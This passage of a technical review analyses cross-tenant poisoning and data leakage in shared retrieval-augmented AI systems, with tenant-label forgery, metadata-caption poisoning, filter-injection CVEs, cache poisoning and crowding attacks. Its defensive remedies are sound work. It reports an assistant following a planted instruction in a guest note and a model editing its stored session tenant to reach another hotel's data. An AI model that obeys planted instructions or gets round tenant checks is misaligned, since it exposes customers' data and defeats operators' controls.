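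He then tested that check against bad labels in two ways. In one test, he randomly changed the sensitivity labels (public, internal, confidential or restricted) on up to 5 percent of the graph's nodes, and nothing leaked. As Thornton explains, the tenant labels provided most of the protection and the test did not change them, so the result doesn't show what happens when tenant labels are wrong. Anyone repeating the test should score it against the original labels, because under the corrupted ones a restricted chunk now marked "public" would count as permitted.

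In the other test, Thornton forged tenant labels by relabelling the attacker's planted nodes with the name of the target tenant, B, at rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. Again, nothing leaked past the check. But the questions came from a user in the attacker's tenant, not from B's clerk, and a chunk relabelled as B's appears only in B's searches.

The check itself settles what would have happened. For user u and item v, it is

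auth(u, v) = (v.tenant = u's tenant) and (v.sensitivity ≤ u's clearance)

A planted chunk labelled "B" and "public" passes the filter for every user at B. Thornton acknowledges that an attacker who can forge metadata can bypass the check, and writes that the check works only if the system assigns the labels and the uploader can't.

In a later survey, *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite Thornton for the claim that such defences "remain vulnerable" when 5 to 10 percent of labels are randomly corrupted. Thornton's test of random corruption stopped at 5 percent, the 10 percent figure comes from his forgery test, and neither test found any leakage. The warning is still right, but it follows from the logic of the check and Thornton's stated assumption, not from a measured failure.

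Corruption rate is a poor measure of this threat because random errors scatter across tenants and mostly hit harmless text, whereas an attacker needs only one chunk with a label they choose. In a store of a million chunks, that is a corruption rate of 0.0001 percent, far below any rate Thornton tested.

The gap may reflect how researchers divide the field. Liu and colleagues sorted 118 papers on RAG defences by what each mainly measured. They put 26 in a group on whether systems block restricted documents or answers, and 47 in a group on resistance to manipulation and the tracing of sources. A forged tenant label belongs to both problems, so researchers working on either one could overlook it.

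### Metadata that changes the ranking

*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) describes MM-MEPA, an attack that also works through metadata and is easy to confuse with label forgery. It alters the descriptive text attached to images: captions, tags and the alternative text that web pages supply for readers who can't see the picture. It does not forge tenant labels, and the system it attacks has no tenants.

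The target is a RAG system that retrieves images together with their text. It scores each entry by combining two similarities:

score = α × (query, image) + (1 − α) × (query, metadata)

Each bracket is the similarity between two embeddings, and α sets the weight of the image. The attacker doesn't alter the image, so only the second term can change. A language model drafts candidate captions that contain the false content. The attacker discards those too dissimilar to the image and keeps the one closest to the expected question.

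Edemacu and Shokri planted one such caption per question, on two question sets with four retrievers and two answering models. On 230 questions from MultimodalQA, the planted entry ranked first for 38 to 87 percent of questions, depending on the retriever. The reported success rate was 37 to 92 percent on that set and 24 to 67 percent on 2,511 questions from WebQA. Rewording the questions made little difference. Checking whether caption and image matched didn't help, because the planted captions matched about as well as the real ones.

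The reported success rates are probably somewhat inflated. On WebQA with one retriever, the planted caption reached the results for 11 percent of questions, yet the attack was counted as successful on 24 to 25 percent. Any answer whose text appears in the planted caption counts as a success, so the figure seems to include answers that matched by coincidence. Coincidental matches can't as easily explain the drop in accuracy with another retriever on the same set, where correct answers fell from 38 to 8 percent.

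MM-MEPA alone does not cross the tenant boundary in a shared store, because A's entry still carries A's label and B's filter still excludes it. But it shows that locking the tenant label leaves other metadata open to manipulation, and that this metadata can decide which admitted entry ranks first. Text-only systems can have the same exposure. According to Barking Iguana, a Bedrock sidecar can flag an attribute for inclusion in the embedding, which adds the attribute's name and value to the chunk's text before the text is embedded. The attacker in Edemacu and Shokri's paper can also edit the metadata of existing entries. If A could do that to B's documents, it could poison B without changing a tenant label.

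### A procedure for labelling

Thornton lists three remedies for forged metadata but tested none of them: system-assigned labels, cryptographic signatures, and regular audits. The steps below expand these into a procedure, and each step prevents a different problem.

**1. The upload service reads the tenant from the authenticated session.** It ignores any tenant named in the request, the file name or the document. If a consultant works for two customers, the session has to record which one is active. Using the session's tenant stops A from claiming to be B, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a B employee's password. The system gives that person's uploads B's label, which is correct under its rules.

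**2. The service overwrites the reserved fields.** It keeps a list of fields that only it may set, such as tenant, uploader, document number and access level. It discards any values the upload supplies for them and writes its own. It also controls anything that later becomes a label. On a folder-based system, it generates the storage path itself and keeps the customer's file name only as a title. On a sidecar-based system, it writes the sidecar where customers can't write. Uploaders still control captions, titles and tags, so an attack like MM-MEPA is still possible within whatever the uploader is allowed to reach.

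**3. Rejecting missing and unknown labels.** An upload or migration that would leave a document without a valid tenant should fail with an error. A database column that can't be empty catches some of these mistakes even when the application doesn't. But in Thornton's graph, the nodes for people and suppliers belonged to no tenant, so the check removed them all, and the permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56. The check also can't detect a label that is valid but false.

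**4. The system should authorise every write, including changes of label.** Moving a chunk from A to B deletes it from A and uploads it to B, so it should require permission for both. Only the provider's staff should be able to set the "shared" label, preferably with a second person's approval. Row-level security can enforce part of this inside the database. Administrators, and anyone who takes over an administrator's account, can still do harm.

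**5. Bind the label to the content.** A plain hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) isn't enough, because whoever changes the label can compute a new hash. The service needs a secret key. It can store with each chunk a tag such as

tag = HMAC(key; tenant, document number, chunk number, version, text)

HMAC is a standard checksum that nobody can compute without the key. Before a chunk goes into the prompt, the software recomputes the tag and discards the chunk if it doesn't match. If someone edits the database and changes A's label to B's, the old tag no longer matches. The same check catches a migration that mixes up labels, unless the migration also issues new tags for the wrong labels.

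The tag proves only that the label hasn't changed since the service signed it. If the service accepted a forged label at upload, the tag will still be valid. An attacker with access to the database could also restore an old version of a chunk with its old, valid tag, so the software must get the current version number from somewhere else. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that practical ways to sign, version and audit documents in large vector stores "remain scarce".

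**6. Logging changes and comparing the log with the labels.** For each upload and each change of label, the log should record the session, the time, and the old and new values. The ingestion service should be able to add entries but not alter them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* suggests append-only logs built on Merkle trees, which are trees of hashes in which altering an old entry changes the hash of the whole. Even a simpler log can be used to list every chunk whose tenant label differs from the tenant of the session that uploaded it. Apart from approved transfers and shared pages, this list should be empty. The check finds a forged label only after it has been applied, and B's clerk may have read the answer by then.

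A compromised ingestion service defeats most of these protections, since it can write a false label, sign it and log a false session to match. Keeping the signing key in a separate service helps only if that service itself verifies the user's login. If it signs whatever the ingestion service sends, the attacker doesn't need the key. An auditor can at least check the forged entries against an independent record, such as the login service's own list of sessions.

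## Attaching the filter to every query

Correct labels protect B only if every search run for B checks them. When B's clerk asks about a supplier's new bank details, the application should read tenant number 207 from the verified login session. It should then send the database the question's embedding with one fixed condition, that the tenant label equals 207. Programmers can get this wrong by taking the number from somewhere else, by leaving the condition off one of the paths that read documents, or by letting a user's input alter the condition.

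### Taking the tenant from the session

*Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial, uses invented companies to show how easily the first mistake can happen. Alice, who works for one company, asks the assistant for another company's expense policy. The application turns her request into a search across "all" tenants, the search code accepts that scope, and Alice gets the other company's private purchasing rules.

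The code that causes the leak in Alice's search can also allow poisoning. Suppose B's clerk asks how companies usually handle changed bank details, and the application again treats the question as a request to search all tenants. A's planted chunk is then ranked against B's own chunks. A can't trigger this search and has to wait for someone at B to ask such a question.

A more careful developer would check that the user has access to whichever tenant the request names. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) tested this check when a language model chooses the tenant. In the hotel management system it tested, each hotel is a tenant. The test account had access to three hotels but was working on one. The model could call a tool that took a hotel number, and the server checked that number against the account's permissions. When a message asked for a second hotel's figures "for a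 comparison", the model requested them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied them all 26 times.

Those 26 might not count as breaches, since the account had access to both hotels and the message asked for the figures. A test that hid an instruction in a guest's note is closer to poisoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction and fetched the other hotel's data in 9 of 18 trials, while the other models never did.

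The permission check would stop such a request when the user is B's clerk, who has access only to tenant 207. It wouldn't help an outside accountant who has both A and B as clients. If the accountant's assistant, while working for B, reads text that directs it to A's files, the check passes and A's planted procedure enters B's work.

Baig and colleagues fix this by removing the hotel number parameter from the tool, so the model can't name a tenant. In 56 trials with the comparison request, the server never accepted a call naming another hotel. Twelve trials still returned the other hotel's data because the model used a command line to edit or replace the file where the test system stored the current hotel. The production system stores this information in a signed login token, which a model can't forge. Removing the parameter therefore works only if the model also can't change where the session's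 tenant is stored.

They also tried keeping the parameter and instructing the model never to fetch another hotel's data. None of the 33 trials leaked, but 15 of them used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused the comparison request even without the instruction. The evidence that the instruction works comes from Claude, which complied with the request every time without the instruction and never in the 18 trials with it. That is a large effect, but a provider can't assume it will hold for a different model or a more persuasive request.

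Even with a signed token, Baig and colleagues' formal guarantee allows a session to read any tenant its user has access to, so the accountant's session must record which client is active, for searches as well as uploads. The code that reads the token can also have bugs. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their parser accepted digits from any script, so a group name written in Arabic-Indic digits gave access to the same tenant as one in ordinary digits, although the two names looked different to an administrator.

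### Paths without a filter

Baig and colleagues argue that if each tool adds its own tenant condition, a system with n tools and m tables has on the order of n × m places where a programmer could forget it. For 30 tools and 20 tables, that is up to 600 places, though few tools read every table. If programmers get each place right 99.5 percent of the time, independently, the chance that all 600 are right is about 5 percent. A forgotten condition produces no error message, because a search over the whole store is a valid search.

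A query path that omits the filter lets tenant A poison tenant B only if A's text reaches something that B's staff or B's assistant will read. That depends on who triggers the path and where its output goes.

| Path without a tenant check | Can it bring A's text to B? | Can it show A B's text? |
|---|---|---|
| Search, or an agent's tool | Yes, when B uses it | Yes, when A uses it |
| Follow-up through a graph or a second table | Yes | Yes |
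| Lookup by document ID | Only if B's session receives the ID of A's document | Yes, if A learns an ID |
| Preview page | Only if someone at B opens A's file | Yes, if A learns an ID |
| Cache keyed by the question alone | Yes, if A asked first | Yes, if B asked first |

#### Document IDs and preview pages

In another part of 大魔術熊貓工程師's demonstration, Alice skips the search and requests another tenant's document by its ID. The lookup code doesn't compare the document's tenant with hers, so she can read it. Hard-to-guess IDs only delay this, because they turn up in citations, browser histories and logs.

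Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, had this fault in its preview page, where users preparing documents for retrieval could view them by file ID. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) reports that the page returned the first 3,000 characters of a file without checking who owned it. Anyone could register for an account on Dify's cloud service. The fault only exposed text on the attacker's screen and did not put it into another customer's prompt.

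Shani and Zaban found two more faults that crossed tenants. A request for a plugin's icon took the tenant's ID from the web address and required no login, though the researchers could reach little beyond performance data this way. The other was in the settings for tracing, which sends a copy of every message and reply to a monitoring service. Any registered user could set up tracing on another customer's public application and receive its conversations. This fault also leaked data, but it did so by letting an attacker change another customer's settings. The same fault in a setting that controls which documents an application searches would have allowed poisoning.

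OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-41949* (2026) lists the preview flaw as affecting versions before 1.14.2. Shani and Zaban describe 1.14.2 as a partial fix for the whole set of flaws and 1.15.0 as a complete fix, so 1.15.0 is the version to install.

#### A new tool for agents

A new interface can lack the tenant filter that the rest of a product applies correctly. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI assistants to outside tools. According to UpGuard (2025), the bug could have exposed one organisation's data to users in others, and Asana took the server offline. The exposure had lasted a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Both accounts describe the bug as a leak, but it could also have allowed poisoning.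 The server supplied text to AI assistants, so a malicious task description planted by one organisation could have entered the input of another's model and affected its output.

#### Graphs and second tables

The filter also has to cover any related material the software fetches after the search. In Thornton's hybrid system, described earlier, the search filtered by tenant label but the graph step that followed didn't. When he repeated the measurement on real text, 69.5 percent of queries brought in something unauthorised with 50,000 Enron emails divided among five departments, compared with 8.5 percent with annual reports from 20 companies. The graph leads outside the user's own files more often when the documents share more names.

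Thornton measured what an attacker's queries retrieved, but the links can also bring an attacker's documents into another tenant's results. Suppose A uploads a document that names one of B's suppliers. B's clerk asks a question, the search correctly returns one of B's chunks naming that supplier, and the graph step moves from the supplier to the chunks that mention it, including A's. A's chunk doesn't have to resemble the question, which nearly removes the ranking condition. It still has to compete for a place, since Thornton's system followed at most ten links from each point, and it would be one of roughly 110 items. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a database engine that applies the tenant limit at both steps, because otherwise foreign facts reach the model "indistinguishable from the caller's own".

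Ordinary database joins, which combine rows from two tables, have the same weakness. In the hotel system, a filter on bookings did not restrict the guest records attached to them, and in the worst case 15.72 percent of rows pointed to a record belonging to another hotel. A retrieval system might filter its chunks and then read each document's title or full text from a second table. This is harmless unless two tenants share a row in that table, perhaps because the provider stores identical files only once. If A can edit the shared row, B reads A's version.

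### Caches

大魔術熊貓工程師 also demonstrates the shared-cache route described earlier. Mallory, at the other company, sends a query. When Alice later sends the same query, she receives Mallory's document even though the search filter is correct.

Some systems also store finished answers. A semantic cache compares the embedding of a new question with those of earlier questions and, if the similarity exceeds a threshold, returns the stored answer without calling the model. *LaCache* (2026) cites evidence that providers widely use such caches across tenants. An attacker can send a question worded so that the model gives a harmful answer, and the cache then serves that answer to anyone who asks something similar. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) rates this as more severe than poisoning the document store, because the stored answer goes straight to the user. When B's clerk asks a question, the planted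 text no longer has to rank among other chunks or influence a model's answer, which are two of the three conditions for a successful attack.

A customer who can upload documents could poison a shared cache with an ordinary question. If A uploads a planted procedure for new bank details and then asks about them, the model correctly answers from that procedure, and the cache can later return the answer to B's clerk.

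Raising the similarity threshold helps only up to a point. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) argues that a semantic cache saves money because different questions can match the same entry, and that this same property lets an attacker's question match a victim's.

The remedy is to include the tenant in the cache key. 大魔術熊貓工程師 builds the key by hashing the tenant, the user and the question as separate fields. Joining them with colons would be unsafe, since tenant "a:b" with user "c" gives the same string as tenant "a" with user "b:c". A semantic cache has no exact key, so its similarity search over stored questions needs its own tenant filter.

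A separate cache for each tenant finds fewer matches, so it saves less money. It can also return a stored result to someone who has since lost access to the document. 大魔術熊貓工程師 therefore stores only document IDs and, after each hit, reloads the documents through a lookup that checks the tenant and whether each document is still valid. A cache of finished answers can't do this unless it also records which documents each answer used.

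### One function for every query

Baig and colleagues route every database query through one module to guard against forgotten tenant conditions. The module can't build a query without a tenant scope, and it always adds the condition, including to joined tables. If a programmer passes it a hand-written query, the program stops with an error, so an omission causes a crash instead of silently exposing every tenant's data. They also analysed the server's code automatically and found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module.

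The application's database account can still read everything, so any code that opens its own connection bypasses the module and can read every tenant's data. Baig and colleagues therefore prefer to enforce the condition inside the database where they can. The module also does not control files, caches or search services outside the database.

The code that attaches the filter must also be safe when no tenant is set. If it leaves out the tenant condition, the search covers the whole store. Baig and colleagues' module fails closed by adding a condition that is always false, so the search returns nothing.

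Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, used a default conversation ID in its chat memory when an application didn't supply one. Sharing that default could expose data between users and place one user's text in another's prompt. Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) says versions 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 remove the default, so an application that supplies no conversation ID now gets an error.

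Failing closed is safe, but it can leave answers badly incomplete. In one large table of the hotel system, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant value, so no filtered query could return them. The danger is that a programmer will respond to customer complaints by letting the filter accept unlabelled rows, which reopens the missing-label route into B's searches.

### Input that changes the filter's meaning

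Many applications let users narrow a search, such as by department or date, and build the filter by pasting the user's input into a text string. If that input contains a quotation mark, the database may read the value as ending there and treat the rest as part of the filter's logic. An attacker can use this to add an alternative condition that every chunk meets, so the tenant condition, though still present, no longer excludes anything.

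Several widely used libraries had this flaw in 2026. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) reports it for values in filters written in JSONPath, a language for querying structured metadata. On the same day, Spring (2026) disclosed a worse flaw in its filter for the MariaDB database, which let an attacker run arbitrary SQL, the language used to read and write databases. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) followed in April and covered field names, called keys, as well as values. The security company Tenable had reported this problem for PgVector, Oracle and Couchbase stores in *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026), its advisory TRA-2026-36. In June, Spring's *CVE-2026-47835* (2026) added three more databases. LangChain4j, another Java library, fixed a similar flaw that month, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55405 Detail* (2026).

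| Flaw | Cause | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-22729 (17 March) | Unescaped values in JSONPath filters | Logged-in users get past metadata access controls | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-22730 (17 March) | Unchecked input in the MariaDB filter | Arbitrary SQL commands | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-40967 (27 April) | Unescaped keys and values in several stores' filters | Users can alter the query | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
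| Spring AI, TRA-2026-36 (27 April) | Filter text pasted into SQL | Reading and deleting across tenants | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-47835 (12 June) | Special characters in Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire filters | Arbitrary queries | 1.0.9, 1.1.8 |
| LangChain4j, CVE-2026-55405 (17 June) | Unescaped keys, and values in MariaDB | Data theft, slowdowns, deletion | 1.2.1-beta8, 1.5.1-beta11, 1.11.8-beta19, 1.16.3-beta26 |

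The Spring AI flaws affect releases in the 1.0 and 1.1 series that came before the fixed versions. A provider that updated in March was still exposed in April, and one that used Elasticsearch was exposed until June.

Tenable's test used a store with five documents from three tenants. A search limited to one tenant should have returned two documents but returned all five, and a manipulated deletion emptied the store. The test application built its filter with the framework's own tools, so following the recommended method didn't protect it. Spring also fixed flaws that let a crafted document ID corrupt a deletion, such as Spring's *CVE-2026-40978* (2026) for Cosmos DB and Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) for Milvus.

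Most of these attacks change only the attacker's own search, so they leak other tenants' data without poisoning their results. However, arbitrary SQL could let A write a chunk under B's label if the application's database account has write permission. Deleting B's documents would only aid poisoning, by removing the genuine procedure that would have contradicted a planted one.

B's own filter might also contain text that an outsider wrote. The LangChain4j advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50596* (2026), warns that applications are exposed if a language model generates their filter keys. If B's assistant writes a filter after reading an email from A, wording in the email could widen B's search. None of the advisories reports such an attack.

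#### A prefix error that needs no attacker's input

LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, had a different fault that is more useful for poisoning. Its Postgres and SQLite stores keep each tenant's items under a namespace, and a search matched every namespace that began with the requested one. A search for tenant 20 therefore also covered tenants 200 to 209. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3636* (2026), no crafted input was needed to trigger this. The fault affected versions before 3.1.1 of both packages, including hosted deployments, and the advisory reports no evidence that anyone exploited it.

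If customers can choose their own names, an attacker could register B's name with a character added to the end. B's searches would then return the attacker's items, but not the other way around.

OSV rates the flaw as medium severity with no effect on integrity, because writing and deleting always used exact matches. The integrity rating is right for the stored data, since nobody could alter B's items, but misleading for an assistant that answers from whatever the search returns.

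#### Remedies and their limits

The standard defence against injection is a parameterised query, which sends values separately from the query's text so the database never treats them as logic. LangGraph's stores already did this but still returned the wrong tenants' items because the value was used as a pattern to match, so the comparison must also be exact. Fixed-length random tenant IDs would also have prevented the error, since none could be the beginning of another.

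Parameters usually can't replace field names or operators, so these need a fixed list of permitted keys. LangChain4j's advisory recommends such a list for anyone who can't update at once, and states that applications with hard-coded keys aren't exposed through them. The list doesn't protect against unsafe values, which were part of the flaw in MariaDB. 大魔術熊貓工程師 hard-codes the field and operator of the tenant condition and takes only the value from the session, escaping special characters.

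Baig and colleagues' module puts any conditions users are allowed to add in brackets and joins them to the tenant condition with "and", so that an "or" inside the brackets can't extend the search to other tenants' rows. They tried four manipulated conditions against live data, and each returned only the permitted tenant's rows. Input that closes the bracket early could still escape the tenant condition, so parameters and fixed keys are still needed.

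## Choosing where the filter runs

A provider can attach the right tenant number to every query and still run the filter in the wrong place. If the customer's software applies the filter, that software can skip it. If the database applies it only after ranking everyone's chunks, other tenants' chunks can take up places that should have gone to B's.

### On the client or on the server

A RAG assistant often works in a loop. The model generates a search query, and the software runs it and returns the results to the model, perhaps several times before the model answers. The loop can run on the provider's server or on the client, the program on the customer's side. Arceo and Narsing tested both arrangements, each with and without a permission check on the search, using the three artificial tenants described earlier.

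Each of the four configurations received 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. Each also received 90 prompt-injection probes, questions worded to make the system bypass its rules, for example by claiming another role or posing as a debugging session.

| Where the loop runs | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that returned foreign text | Injection probes that did |
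|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Client | Yes | None | None |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Server | Yes | None | None |

The injection probes failed because the check runs inside the search and uses the user's identity, so the wording of the question can't affect it. Because these probes put the manipulative text in the user's question, they don't show whether a model would follow instructions in a document that A had planted.

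Zero out of 300 also doesn't rule out a rare fault. If a filter failed at random on two in every thousand queries, as in the earlier estimate, 300 probes would miss the fault about 55 percent of the time. The logic of the check is the stronger reason to trust the result, provided the four assumptions about logins, labels, the model and the database hold.

#### Why the client-side check also scored zero

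The test client always called the search function that had the check. A modified client could call one without it, and leakage would return to its unchecked level. When the loop runs on the server, the client controls the query but not how the search runs.

Running the filter in the client matters more for leakage than for poisoning. A can easily read B's files by tampering with its own client, but to poison B's answers it needs B's client to skip the filter, which B has no reason to allow. This could still happen by accident, for instance if B's staff write a script that calls the unfiltered search or keep using an old version of the client. If the client also sets the tenant label at upload, A can use its own client to store a chunk under B's label.

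Running the loop on the server is slower than running it on the client. With the check on, the median answer took 6.4 seconds on the server and 3.4 on the client, and at 25 simultaneous requests, throughput was 2.6 queries per second on the server and 4.2 on the client. The check added only about 19 milliseconds, most of it for verifying the login. A provider that can't accept the slower setup could leave the loop on the client and give it no unfiltered search to call.

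#### What the probes imply for poisoning

The zero result also applies to poisoning if the labels are correct, because a search that excludes everything labelled A also excludes A's planted chunk. The 98 to 100 percent result applies less directly. When B's clerk asks about B's own procedures, B's chunks compete with A's for places in the search results. But an attacker would write the planted chunk to rank for B's questions, and the test documents weren't written that way.

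Arceo and Narsing's separate benchmark with synthetic embeddings comes closer to measuring what an honest user would notice. It scored each query by the position of the first correct chunk, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The average was 0.700 without the check and 1.000 with it. Without the check, other tenants' chunks often ranked above the correct one, even though nobody was attacking.

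### Before or after the similarity search

In post-filtering, the database searches first and filters afterwards:

1. It ranks all tenants' chunks by similarity to the clerk's question.
2. It keeps the best few as a candidate pool.
3. It discards every chunk in the pool whose label isn't B's.
4. It returns the k best of those that remain, or fewer if fewer remain.

Pre-filtering finds the chunks labelled B and ranks only those. In the five-chunk store from the first section, with k and the pool both set to three, post-filtering picks a1, b1 and b2, discards a1 and returns the other two. Pre-filtering returns b1, b2 and b3. Neither shows the clerk any of A's text, but post-filtering leaves out b3.

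#### What an approximate index does

Comparing a question with every chunk in a large store is slow, so most vector databases use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which examines only a small part of the store and occasionally misses a close match. Recall, the usual measure of these misses, is the share of the true top k chunks that the search returns.

The most common type of vector index, HNSW, is a graph that links each chunk to similar chunks. A search starts in a sparse upper layer, moves from chunk to chunk towards the question, and descends to denser layers. In the bottom layer, it keeps a queue of the best candidates found so far. Another type, IVFFlat, sorts the chunks into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question.

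A filter that admits few chunks causes problems for both. pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, applies filters after scanning an approximate index. According to its documentation, in a copy hosted by the database company pgEdge, if 10 percent of rows pass the filter, the default queue of 40 leaves only four rows on average. In a store shared equally by 500 tenants, B owns 0.2 percent of the chunks. If those chunks were scattered at random, an average of 0.08 would remain, and at least 92 percent of B's searches would return nothing. Real tenants should do better because their questions tend to be about their own documents.

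Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* that writers use "pre-filtering" for two methods. One compares the question with every permitted chunk, which gives exact results. The other marks the permitted chunks and then searches the graph as usual. This search still has to pass through forbidden chunks to reach permitted ones, and in FAISS, a widely used search library, both kinds of chunk share one queue. When the filter excludes around 90 percent of the store, forbidden chunks fill the queue and recall drops sharply.

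Following only the links between permitted chunks isn't a reliable alternative. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) warns that under a strict filter, the permitted part of the graph may have too few links for the search to get through it.

*RACORN* (2026) measured several methods with filters that admitted between 0.1 and 3 percent of the data. Two specialised graph methods lost recall as the filter tightened. Ordinary HNSW kept its recall, but its search time grew in inverse proportion to the share admitted. At 0.1 percent, exact pre-filtering was the fastest method on all five datasets, 6 to 238 times faster than the paper's own graph method at a recall of 0.9. These timings assume the database already has the list of permitted chunks.

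For a small customer in a large shared store, then, the exact method is probably both the safest and the fastest. If B has 2,000 chunks out of a million, the database makes 2,000 comparisons and misses nothing. Milvus, a dedicated vector database, switches from the graph to the exact method automatically. Amanbayev and colleagues found that it does so when a filter excludes more than 93 percent of the vectors, and that the exact scan typically takes 1 to 5 milliseconds per segment of data. Under looser filters, Milvus keeps forbidden and permitted chunks in separate queues so that they don't compete.

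#### How much post-filtering can lose

Arceo and Narsing measured the loss in sqlite-vec, a small database that can't filter during the search. They fetched five times as many chunks as they needed, then filtered.

| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No text from other tenants got through at any size. Databases that filter during the search reportedly keep Recall@5 (recall for the top five results) at 1.000 throughout.

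Recall in these figures equals 100 divided by the number of chunks, which is suspiciously neat. A tenant with a fixed 20 chunks, scattered at random in a growing store, would produce this pattern. A pool of 25 would contain 25 × 20 / N of its chunks on average, and dividing by five gives 100/N. If the test simulated this, recall fell because the tenant's share of the store shrank, and a customer that grew along with the store wouldn't see the same fall. The pattern would also appear if the number of relevant documents grew while the list stayed at five, in which case the table overstates the loss. Either way, the 0.002 figure doesn't apply to every store with 50,000 chunks.

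Another of their results is consistent with the same problem. In the benchmark with synthetic embeddings, precision (the share of returned chunks that are relevant) rose from 0.200 to 0.433 with the check. They attribute the increase to removing other tenants' noise, but a separate index for each tenant, which contains no such noise, scored only 0.200. One relevant chunk in a list of five gives 0.200, and lists of two or three with one relevant chunk each could average about 0.433. The improvement may therefore come largely from the filter shortening the lists.

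#### The case of pgvector

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, and name pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. But pgvector filters after the search when PostgreSQL uses the approximate index. Kumar adds that this also happens when row-level security supplies the tenant condition, so a request for ten rows can return one or none. No error appears, but the assistant gives a less complete answer, and in Kumar's experience teams often blame the model or the embeddings.

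One remedy is for the provider to put an ordinary index on the tenant column, so that PostgreSQL can fetch B's rows and compare them exactly. The provider should then check that PostgreSQL does so, because Amanbayev and colleagues found that it often used the approximate index even where the exact method would have been about as fast. The other remedy is iterative scanning, which PostgreSQL's *pgvector 0.8.0 released* announced as a fix for "overfiltering". According to pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*, the database keeps scanning until it has enough results or reaches a set limit. The feature is off by default, and Kumar gives the standard limit for HNSW as 20,000 rows.

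### Crowding B's own chunks out

Lost recall sounds like a matter of quality, but an attacker could cause it on purpose. Suppose the clerk's search returns k = 5 chunks from a pool of 20, and the filter then removes A's. What the clerk gets depends on how many of the 20 places A has taken:

| A's chunks in the pool | B's chunks in the pool | Results for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
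| 20 | 0 | 0 |

In general, let the pool hold αk chunks, and let h be the share of them that belong to other tenants. The filter leaves (1 − h)αk, which is less than k exactly when

h > 1 − 1/α

Here α is 4, so too few chunks remain to fill the list once foreign chunks exceed 75 percent of the pool. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states this threshold for a related case, where the filter hides new uploads that haven't been vetted.

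A's chunks never reach the model in this attack, so they don't need to contain text that would mislead it. The assistant might tell the clerk that it found no procedure for changed bank details, or answer from general knowledge and leave out the instruction to ring the number on file. A test that checks the results for another tenant's text would always pass.

B's chunks drop out of the pool starting with the least similar. With 16 of A's chunks in the pool, B loses its fifth-best match and keeps the other four. To remove b1, the chunk that tells the clerk to ring the supplier, A needs 20 chunks that rank above it.

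Filling the top results for a chosen question may not be hard. In tests reported in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), ten planted documents took all ten top places in a store of 100,000, and an average of 9.9 with a live HNSW index. Ordinary sentences that repeated the question's terms and added a claim also worked. The number of planted documents needed doesn't depend on the size of the store, because they only have to rank above whatever else is near that question. Approximate indexes don't offer protection in themselves either. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found a related attack about as effective against three of them as against exact search.

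In Pathak and Sharma's study, the attacker knew the exact question, and the document store had one owner and no tenant filter. Xu and colleagues used a filter, but only to hide unvetted uploads. Neither study tested whether one tenant's documents could crowd out another's, so the attack is an inference from the arithmetic and these two sets of results.

Xu and colleagues show how much the location of the hidden chunks matters. In all of their tests, the filter hid 30 percent of the store. With a pool twice the size of k, 0.7 percent of searches returned too few chunks when the hidden chunks were scattered at random, 8 percent when they were in clusters, and 26 percent when the researchers placed them near the test questions. With a pool four times the size of k, every search returned enough. An attacker could still fill a pool that size by adding more chunks. Enlarging the pool from 20 to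 40 only raises the number of chunks A needs to 40, and one long document might supply them.

Crowding can also happen without an attacker. Suppose all 500 customers are wholesalers, and each has one chunk about changed bank details that matches the clerk's question equally well. B's chunk then has a 4 percent chance (20 in 500) of being in the pool.

Exact pre-filtering removes the problem because A's chunks never compete with B's. Iterative scanning makes the attack much harder, since A would need thousands of chunks near the question to use up the scan limit. Some of the risk remains in a graph search with a single queue, even though the database's term for it is pre-filtering. According to a calculation in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), the queue in a mixed index must grow in proportion to how much of the index the user may not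 see, until the search amounts to a full scan. A provider can also watch for searches that return too few results. If B has hundreds of chunks and a search for five returns two, something has crowded out the rest.

A second check after the search is still worth keeping. When Xu and colleagues changed a chunk's status in Milvus, the filter inside the index kept returning the chunk for a median of about 0.3 seconds under the two weaker consistency settings. They saw no outdated results under the two stronger settings. A final check against an up-to-date record removes outdated results, and it rarely shortens the list because the first filter has already removed other tenants' chunks.

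### What post-filtering can reveal

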